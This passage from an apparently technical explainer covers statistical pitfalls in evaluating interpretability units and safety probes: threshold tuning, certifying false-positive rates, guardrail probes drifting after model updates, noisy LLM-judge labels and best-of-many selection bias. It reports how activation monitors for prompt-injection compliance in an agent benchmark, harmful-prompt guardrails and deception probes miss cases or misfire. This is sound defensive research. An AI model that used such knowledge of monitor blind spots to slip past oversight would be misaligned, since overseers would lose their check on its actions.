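The operator has to guess the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the guesses can be rough. If a miss were as bad as 10 or 40 false alarms instead of 20, the best false-positive rate would be 0.12% or 0.50%, still far below 6.7%. Estimating L is harder, because few test inputs have scores near a high threshold.

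### Tuning the cut-off on the test data

A researcher who tries many thresholds on a test set and reports the best one will overstate the unit's accuracy, because that threshold did best partly by chance. A useless unit has a true J of 0 at every threshold, but on a sample of 20 inputs that contain the concept and 20 that do not, its highest J will average 0.17. With 1,000 of each, the average falls to 0.03.

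*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect in simulated studies drawn from a large pooled database. It chose the best cut-off in each study and compared its accuracy in that study with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 or higher in the full database.

| Participants in the study | Average overestimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|
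| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value at every sample size. Sensitivity was less accurate, probably because fewer participants had depression than did not, so chance affected it more.

Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues do this for their percentile cut-offs, picking α for each measure on a small validation set of neurons. Gale and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes informedness on the same images they use to report it. But they had about 700 images per class on average, so tuning the threshold for a given class would raise a useless unit's measured informedness by only about 0.02.

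### Certifying a false-positive rate

Using separate data removes the bias, but the true false-positive rate remains uncertain. If an operator sets the threshold so that 5% of a sample of negatives (inputs without the concept) score above it, the true rate will exceed 5% about half the time. A cautious operator would want to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%.

Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent negatives that played no part in training the unit. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed. The true false-positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below t, which means that all m negatives scored below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95^m. This has to be at most 0.05:

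m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 negatives. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the general formula, m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where m is the number of negatives, α is the target rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a 1% target at the same confidence, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the minimum is 299. For a 0.1% target, it is 2,995.

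With only the minimum number of negatives, the certified threshold is usually much stricter than necessary. The true false-positive rate at the highest of 59 scores averages 1/60, or 1.7%, so the unit misses cases it would catch at a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. Larger samples allow lower thresholds. With 100 negatives, the operator can use the second-highest score, and with 372, the twelfth-highest.

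The guarantee holds only if the negatives are independent and come from the population of inputs on which the unit will be used. Fifty-nine tokens from one document would not meet the independence requirement.

### Tokens, inputs and tasks

As with the Gemini probes on long prompts, every extra token gives a unit another chance of a false alarm, so a low rate per token can mean a high rate per document. If each of n chances has a false-positive rate p, and the chances are independent, the probability of no alarm is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one is

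1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI agent works on a harmless task in ten steps, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With 20 steps it is 64%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that without independence the rate per task could be anywhere from p to np, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. For ten steps, this is from 5%, if the alarms always go off together, to 50%, if they never coincide. The rate per step alone therefore doesn't determine the rate per task.

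Breast cancer screening has the same problem. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites estimates that 20% of European women screened every two years and 61% of US women screened every year will have at least one false positive in ten screenings. If the risk were independent and equal at each screening, it would be about 2% per screening for the European women and 9% for the US women.

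An operator who wants a 5% false-alarm rate per task could lower the rate per step to 0.5%, which is safe however the alarms are related. Certifying that rate would take 598 independent steps. A simpler method is to set the threshold using the highest score from each of 59 independent harmless tasks, which accounts for any dependence between steps within a task.

Using the highest token score can also help a unit catch more cases. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues studied directions in a model's activations that represent concepts in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025). In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level. Detecting concepts from the strongest tokens alone gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs,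 compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over tokens. Lowering the cut-off beyond the top 5–10% of scores on tokens with the concept made detection worse.

The 98th percentile would be far too low a threshold for whole images. By definition, 2% of tokens without the concept exceed it, so an image with 100 independent tokens would have an 87% chance of a false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring parts of an image are not independent, but the threshold still has to be set using whole images.

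### Gao's tests of locked thresholds

Gao tested how well thresholds work when the operator chooses them in advance on separate cases and does not change them afterward. The most demanding test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result, such as a message, that contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Probes used the agent's activations just after it read the result to predict whether it would carry out the instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor, and as caught if any harmful attempt did.

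One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. At the threshold locked for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged nothing, so it missed all 38 cases with a harmful attempt and raised no false alarms.

A unit with a high AUROC can still miss every input with the concept when the false-positive rate must be low. Suppose 8% of negatives score above every input with the concept, and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% lies above every input with the concept. AUROC covers all thresholds, and most of them produce too many false positives for a monitor with a strict limit.

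Gao's main monitors read the activations at the last token of the request, alone or together with features of the text. Their thresholds were meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but the actual rates were 18.7% (14 of 75) and 20.0% (15 of 75). Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17% if the test cases had come from the same population as those used to set the threshold. A monitor that used only the text also reached 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to activations.

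The overshoot may depend on how many attempts make up a case. When Gao repeated the analysis on smaller samples with one, three or five attempts per case, resetting the thresholds each time, the text-only and combined monitors gave false alarms in 9% to 13% of cases. The main test had only 38 harmful cases, short of its planned minimum of 40, but two more could hardly have changed the conclusion about the monitor that caught none. The upper 95% confidence limit on that monitor's sensitivity is about 8%.

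Monitors that combined activations and text did better in two other tests.

| Task | AUROC | Caught at 5% target | Caught at 10% target | Caught by text alone at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 38% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 61% |

Activations clearly helped here, though the monitors still missed many cases. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 negatives for setting thresholds, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. The combined monitor's false-positive rate in the test was just 0.7%, far below the 5% allowed. A fourth test, with an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 independent negatives. Even a 10% target requires at least 29, so Gao set no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.874.

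The monitor with the highest AUROC may not perform best at the false-positive rate where it will be used. Gao retrained a refusal monitor to do well only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

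### Frozen thresholds after a model update

Companies regularly replace their language models, and a probe trained on the old model may stay in place. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced each model with its successor without changing the probe or the threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates of models with up to nine billion parameters.

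| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-following version | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2, between two stages of training | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

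After the first of these updates, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios over 1,000 random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.) Sensitivity doubled, but the likelihood ratio of an alarm fell from 39 to 5. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the PPV would drop from 28% to 5%. At another layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5% before the update. The last update in the table had the opposite effect, and the probe missed far more harmful prompts than before.

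The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the study's first phase, which mostly covered updates from a base model to an instruction-following version. In the second phase, which mostly covered later updates to instruction-following models, the rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the results do not show which kind of update is safer.

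AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged while pushing benign prompts over the threshold. If benign scores followed a normal distribution, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim found that two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, explain most of the change. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their model replaces each old score x with

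μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90%, compared with 73% if only the mean was allowed to change. For the 22 combinations whose false-positive rate had moved substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. The model needs the scores from after the update, so it explains the change but cannot forecast it.

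An operator can catch most of these failures by running stored benign prompts through the new model and counting how many the detector flags. In the first phase, across all tested layers, this check identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89% of the rest. A check based on large drops in AUROC identified 2% of the same cases.

Resetting the threshold is almost as easy. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase tests. The reset required no new labels because the prompts were already known to be benign. But the prompts must resemble current traffic, and the reset does not restore the old sensitivity. For the Mistral update with the largest rise,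 sensitivity was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

The reset also meets the target false-positive rate only on average. It sets the threshold at roughly the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 1%, an operator would have to flag only prompts that score above the fifth-highest, and so would catch fewer harmful prompts.

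## Who decides whether the concept was present

Every accuracy figure so far has depended on reference labels. In the legal-text example, a person marked each passage as legal or not, and every disagreement counted as the feature's mistake, though some could have been the person's. The vicious circle Yerushalmy described in the 1940s, in which checking a test requires another test, also applies to neural networks.

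### Four sources of labels

| Source | Who decides | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated dataset | Annotators who worked earlier, often for another purpose | Their categories may not match the unit's name, and they may have left some examples of the concept unlabelled |
| Human raters | People who read each input for the study | They misread inputs and disagree about borderline cases |
| Language-model judge | A model prompted with a definition of the concept | It can repeat one mistake on every similar input |
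| Generated texts | Whoever wrote the prompt: a text counts as positive if the prompt asked for the concept | The generator may leave the concept out, or include it in texts meant to lack it |

Expert raters often disagree. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement rates of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, review AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. Two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of teeth. Even two specialists who always agreed would probably miss most cases, because in a study of cadavers a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed.

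Language-model judges can come close to human raters. *C²R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict from a description whether an SAE feature would fire on a text, and reports that the model's answers matched people's 97.3% of the time. The correlation was only 0.74, which can happen when one answer is much more common than the other. For instance, if people answered "yes" for 5.5% of texts, the model could match them on 97.3% of all texts and still miss a quarter of the ones they marked "yes".

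Sometimes the label is the weakest part of the study. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained a model to describe SAE features, and a judge scored its descriptions against existing automatic labels. The researchers then read 100 descriptions that had scored zero. The existing label was poor in 43.5% of cases, the judge was wrong in 11%, and the trained model was wrong in only 27%.

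Researchers who generate texts don't have to search for examples of a rare concept, but the prompt records only what they asked for. Someone still has to check the generated texts, as Tian and colleagues did with blinded raters.

### A good judge and a rare concept

Suppose a judge has sensitivity r and false-positive rate g, and its errors are independent of the unit's. That is, among inputs with the concept, the judge is no more likely to err where the unit errs, and the same holds among inputs without it. With the unit's sensitivity s, its false-positive rate f and the base rate p,

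apparent sensitivity = (prs + (1 − p)gf) / (pr + (1 − p)g)

A unit's sensitivity, measured against the judge's labels, is the share of inputs that the judge labels as containing the concept and on which the unit fires, divided by the share that the judge labels as containing the concept. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the same formula using numbers of patients.

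Take a concept with a base rate of 0.1%, a unit with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Judge labels as present | Unit fires on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | 1,000 | 950 | 855 |
| **Concept absent** | 999,000 | 9,990 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 955 |

The unit's apparent sensitivity is 955/10,940, or 8.7%, because more than nine in ten of the judge's positive labels are wrong. A perfect unit would also score 8.7% (950/10,940), so this figure cannot be used to tell the two units apart. Many real judges are less accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when judging whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism.

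The other measures barely change. Apparent specificity is still 99.0%, and apparent PPV is 8.8% instead of 8.3%. The distortion comes from inputs on which the unit is silent. The judge counts 9,985 of these as misses, but only 95 are real. Labelling a random sample of these inputs corrects verification bias, but if a language model does the labelling, nearly all the misses it finds may be labelling errors.

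Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for radiology, where researchers use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports. They scored a perfect diagnostic model against imperfect labels on 10,000 synthetic cases. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a label specificity of 95%, but both the paper's results and the formula show that it corresponds to 90%. At 95% it would be 69%.) When 90% of cases had the disease and the labels had a sensitivity of 90%, the model's apparent specificity fell to about 53%.

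### When the unit and the judge make the same mistakes

A unit and a judge that read the same text may make errors on the same hard negatives. For example, both might flag a novel's lying narrator as deception. In the worked case, the unit and the judge each wrongly flag 9,990 inputs. The next table varies only the number of inputs that both wrongly flag.

| Shared false positives | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent PPV |
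|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| 100 (independent errors) | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 4,995 | 53% | 54% |
| 9,990 | 99% | 99.6% |

The unit's true sensitivity is 90% and its true PPV is 8.3% in every row. In the last row it looks almost perfect, although 92% of its firings are on inputs without the concept.

Sensitivity also looks too high when the test and the reference tend to miss the same people. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference finds only half of the people with the disease but never labels a healthy person as having it. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's. If the test and reference results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the apparent sensitivity is 96%, because the reference also misses most of the people the test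 misses.

A useless classifier can look good if it shares the reference's errors. In one of Foody's scenarios, a classifier does no better than a coin toss, and the reference mislabels 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. At a base rate of 50%, the classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity would both be 80%.

Studies of dental AI often judge a system against a human reading of the same image, so the system and the reference can share errors. Of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, 33 used this kind of reference, and another had an unclear one. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against such readings and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that specialists had read separately. The two evaluations covered different patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

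### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating a base rate with an imperfect test. If the judge labels a share m of inputs as positive, then

p = (m − g) / (r − g)

In the worked case, m is 1.094%, and (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) gives the true base rate of 0.1%. If the researcher took the judge's false-positive rate to be 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would be slightly negative. Measuring this rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 10,000 human-labelled inputs without the concept. Similarly, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity on one dataset from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

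*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges and gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest use the correction when the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured base rate. They estimate the judge's error rates on samples drawn the same way as the data.

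A judge's error rates may not carry over to a new setting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's Youden's index was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Fiedler also found a case in which applying one model's calibration to both models reversed their apparent ranking. A researcher who has measured a judge's accuracy on "legal text" should therefore measure it again for "deception".

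The same formula can correct a unit's sensitivity if the researcher applies it separately to the inputs on which the unit fires and those on which it is silent. The results are the shares a and b in Begg and Greenes' correction for verification bias. In the worked case, the judge marks the concept as present in 8.77% of the first group and 1.0095% of the second. The corrected shares, 8.26% and 0.0101%, give the true sensitivity of 90%, but the second share depends on a difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

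All this assumes that the test and the reference make errors independently. Sherwin makes the same assumption, and in one of Sherwin's examples the correction visibly fails. The reference has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the correction raises the test's specificity from 80% to a reported 100%. The formula actually gives 101.5%, which is impossible, so the assumptions and the counts are slightly inconsistent. When the test and the reference share errors, the correction often produces no impossible value to reveal the problem.

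Researchers can also reduce the judge's errors before correcting for them by having a second judge check every positive label. If the second judge in the worked case were as accurate as the first and erred independently, the share of positive labels that are correct would rise from 9% to 90%, and the unit's apparent sensitivity would rise to 81%. Two language models are likely to share some errors, so a person is probably a better second judge.

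### Descriptions written from the activations

Incorporation bias arises when the test result forms part of the reference. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews studies of whether the tongue's appearance reveals certain syndromes of traditional Chinese medicine. The definitions of those syndromes included, or may have included, the same tongue signs, so the reference partly repeated the test. A milder problem occurs when the person applying the reference knows the test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias and notes that a positive result may lead whoever reads the reference scan to search it more carefully.

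Automated naming has a similar problem. One model writes a description of the unit from a set of texts, and a second model often uses that description to judge similar texts. If the unit fires on leases and employment contracts, the description will probably be "contracts", and the unit will do well on further contracts. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the description predicts the unit's activation on such texts, but it is no evidence that the unit detects legal text, or any other concept chosen beforehand. If the researcher also rewrites the description after each failure, they are fitting the reference to the unit.

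The test items can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. In one kind of test, a language model is given a feature's description and a short text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For 500 random GPT-2 features, the activating texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

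Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Under a different assumption about where the marks fell in the non-activating texts, the rule scored 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it on the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score on these items is weak evidence that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

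Chen then cut passages from ordinary text at random positions, which removed the clue. A commercial model called Jev predicted each token's activation from the description, and its predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations. With descriptions shuffled between features, the correlation was 0.013. This comparison is an easy way to check that the judge is using the description.

Several precautions keep the reference standard separate from the unit. Researchers can write the description from one set of documents and test it on another, which they should choose without regard to the unit's activations. They can also blind the judges. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a language model classified features without seeing the labels an automatic classifier had given them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), human annotators rated features without seeing a language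 model's verdicts. By contrast, the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people's labels towards that verdict.

To test a claim about a concept chosen in advance, researchers should also define the concept and settle borderline cases before they look at the unit. They can then label the inputs once and use the same labels for every unit. None of this prevents the judge and the unit from making the same errors, as Alkhattab and Bokhary point out for blinding. Misleading words that activate the unit can still fool a blinded judge. Avoiding that takes evidence that was unavailable to the unit, such as a record of what the model was told in another conversation.

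### Swapping the explainer and the scorer

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the models that produce it. In many language models, a few activations are so large that most of the variation lies along one direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct that direction from a different set of features each time they are trained, and these features then appear to be the most important. To fix this, Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without this direction.

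Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict whether the feature would fire on texts from separate articles. They then swapped the two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The AUROC here treats the feature's firing as the truth, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, and the predicting model's confidence as the test. The table shows the averages for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model.

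| Features | Qwen describes, Mistral scores | Mistral describes, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most important, standard SAE | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| 100 random, standard SAE | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| 100 most important, repaired SAE | 0.732 | 0.743 |
| 100 random, repaired SAE | 0.755 | 0.755 |

The same standard features look almost uninterpretable in one arrangement and moderately interpretable when the two models swap the roles of describing and scoring. The swap raised the score of the important features but lowered that of the random ones, so adding a constant to correct for a strict or lenient judge would not remove the difference. Both arrangements support the claim that the repair helps on this model, but the estimated gain is 0.181 in one and 0.074 in the other. Since both roles changed at once, it is unclear whether the descriptions or the scoring caused the difference. Having each model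 score both sets of descriptions would separate the two effects.

### Concepts with no agreed reference

A careful reader can usually decide whether a passage is legal text. Deception is harder to judge from the text alone because it depends on what the model represents as true and perhaps on its goals. Researchers therefore label deception by something they can observe, such as an instruction to lie or, in Liars' Bench, a statement that contradicts the model's consistent output elsewhere. When the labels are based on an instruction to lie, a unit could match them perfectly by detecting the instruction instead of the deception.

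Medicine often uses a panel of experts when no single test is good enough. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial of two kinds of scan, explains that showing the panel the scans under test risks incorporation bias, but hiding them may lead to wrong diagnoses. As a compromise, the panel can record an opinion without the scans and then reconsider after seeing them. Panels usually have to answer yes or no even when unsure, and Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, warn that this can bias the estimated accuracy. A panel judging whether a model was deceptive could see the model's reasoning and its answers in other conversations but not the probe's score, and could give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

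*Latent class models* estimate the accuracy of several tests without treating any of them as the truth. If two tests err independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the condition itself. The covariance of their results is

p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the tests' Youden's indices. Two tests are not enough, because they provide three independent frequencies from which to estimate five unknowns: the base rate and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Three tests provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, as *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification* explains in a genetic application. The estimates then rest entirely on the assumption of independent errors, with no data left over to check it.

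Using more tests allows some checking. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* applies the method to five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on samples from 623 patients. The best model allowed for shared errors among three tests that used similar chemistry. Its results suggested that the usual reference, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, missed some infections and so made the other tests look less accurate than they were.

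A researcher could combine a deception probe, a language-model judge and a human rater in this way. But a latent class is only whatever best explains the agreement between the tests. If all three respond to the words "I do not know", the latent class model will estimate how well they detect denials of knowledge, and its output will not show that this differs from detecting deception. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend that studies without an independent reference describe their result as agreement with expert readers. A paper on a deception probe could similarly report the probe's agreement with a named judge under a stated definition of lying.

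## Picking the best detector out of thousands of units

Even with accurate reference labels, the way a researcher chooses a unit can bias its score. To detect legal text, a researcher could test one feature named in an earlier study, or score every unit in a layer or dictionary against the labels and report the highest scorer. The score of a unit named in advance is right on average, but the highest of thousands of scores is usually too high because the top unit's rank is partly due to chance. Picking the best of many thresholds on the test data is a milder form of the same error.

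### Screening and validation in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they search blood samples for markers of a disease. According to *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, it is perfectly valid to compute an AUROC for each of hundreds of substances and select the one with the highest, but a marker found by chance loses its value in new samples.

Medicine therefore separates discovery from validation. *Biomarkers for Allogeneic HCT Outcomes*, a review of markers for stem-cell transplants, describes a discovery phase with 20 to 40 cases and controls. Any marker with an AUROC above 0.70 advances to later phases. With 20 cases and 20 controls, a useless marker has about a 1.5% chance of passing. *A simple method to combine multiple molecular biomarkers for dichotomous diagnostic classification* uses an ovarian cancer dataset with 15,154 markers. If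 all of them were useless, about 230 would pass with 20 cases and 20 controls, and about 16 would pass with 40 of each. These false positives are tolerable only because later phases retest the markers that pass. *A systematic approach to biomarker discovery* recommends that an independent group repeat the work before a final validation on a large, separate set of samples.

Few promising markers may hold up when retested. *Ovarian cancer screening* describes a retest of 35 of the most promising markers on stored samples taken from 118 women in the six months before their diagnosis and from 951 controls. CA125, the marker that researchers had hoped to improve on, had the highest sensitivity, at 86%. The next best marker had 73%, and a panel of 28 markers did no better than CA125 alone. The review attributes these results to a lack of rigour in every phase of the research, so chance findings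 are only part of the explanation.

### The best of 16,384 useless units

A useless unit's measured AUROC varies around 0.5 from sample to sample. With n₁ inputs that contain the concept, n₀ that do not, and no ties, the standard deviation is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

With 20 of each, the standard deviation is √(41/4,800), or 0.092. If 16,384 such units are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will average 0.87, which is 3.97 standard deviations above 0.5. The exact distribution has thinner tails, so the true figure is nearer 0.85. The table uses the normal approximation.

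| Useless units searched | Best AUROC, 20 inputs of each kind | 100 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 16,384 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Adding inputs helps much more than searching fewer units. With only 20 inputs of each kind, the search can also pick the wrong unit. If the layer contained one real detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, at least one useless unit would score higher by chance in roughly three out of four searches.

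Training a linear probe is also a search, over every possible direction in the activations. With 40 inputs and 2,304 activations per input, a probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on its own training data is therefore no evidence that it detects the concept.

### Sparse and correlated activations

An SAE feature is zero on many inputs, and these ties pull its AUROC towards 0.5. A feature that fires on k of the 40 inputs, where k is at most 20, can have an AUROC of at most 0.5 + k/40. To reach 0.87, it would have to fire on at least 15 inputs, all containing the concept. If each of 16,384 useless features fired at random on 1% of inputs, the best would probably fire on three or four inputs with the concept and none without it, giving an AUROC of at most 0.60.

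Sparsity limits how much picking the best unit inflates the AUROC, but not the PPV. About 13 of those useless features would fire on exactly three of the 40 inputs, all containing the concept, so each would have a measured PPV of 100%.

Units in the same layer often respond to similar things, which reduces the number of independent chances for a high score. If 16,384 units behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the expected best score would be 0.80 instead of 0.87. Correlation also means that units that score high by chance appear in groups, so ten high-scoring units with similar activations are hardly better evidence than one. Dependence between inputs, however, raises the expected best score. If the 20 legal passages came from only four contracts, every unit's score would vary more than the formula predicts.

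### Testing the winner on new inputs

The simplest remedy is to test the winning unit on inputs that weren't used to choose it. If the unit is useless, its expected AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.50. On another 20 inputs of each kind, it would score between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time. With 100 of each, that range narrows to 0.42–0.58. A unit with a true AUROC of 0.80 would usually score between 0.74 and 0.86 on the same number of inputs.

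A unit can also pass the new test with a much lower AUROC. With 20 inputs of each kind, the best of 16,384 units needs an AUROC of about 0.92 to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of units tested. If a researcher tests only ten finalists on the new inputs, a unit needs 0.74, and a single unit named in advance needs about 0.65.

The detector with the highest score needs to be tested again on new data, even if every candidate was scored on held-out data. *Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction* explains that the highest score is still biased upwards after researchers correct each candidate's score for having been fitted and tested on the same data. For example, someone might train a probe on each of 40 layers, score each probe on held-out inputs and report the best one. Because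 those inputs helped choose the probe, a third set is needed to measure its accuracy.

Some interpretability studies already select units and score them on separate data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) selects SAE features on one set of particle events and scores probes built from them on another. It also compares each candidate with features that fire about equally often. Testing on new inputs from the same source removes the upward bias that comes from picking the top scorer, but it does not correct spectrum bias or labeling errors.

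### Corrections for a search

If labels are too scarce to set some aside, statistical methods can correct for having searched through many units. Without correction, about 819 of 16,384 useless units would pass a test at the 5% level. Some methods limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of making even one false discovery. Others limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected units. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes limiting the false discovery rate as much less conservative and suited to exploratory work. Methods also differ in what they count as a false discovery.

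| Method | What counts as a false discovery | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test with a maximum statistic | A selected unit that is statistically independent of the concept | At most a 5% chance of any false discovery | Without an association, every reordering of the labels is equally probable |
| Knockoffs | A selected feature that adds no information about the label beyond the other features | At most 10% of selections are false, on average | The researcher knows the joint distribution of the features |
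| Sequential e-value tests | A selected feature whose removal does not affect the model's performance on the task | At most 5% of selections are false, on average, whenever the researcher stops | The evidence does not grow on average when removal has no effect |

The percentages are the targets that the studies below used, and a researcher can choose others.

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, rescores every unit and records the highest score. After 999 shuffles, the researcher counts the shuffles whose highest score was at least as high as the best unit's score on the real labels, adds one, and divides by 1,000 to get the p-value. If the best unit scored 0.87 and 480 shuffles produced a score at least that high, the p-value would be 0.481. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the test accounts for sparse and correlated units without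 any formula.

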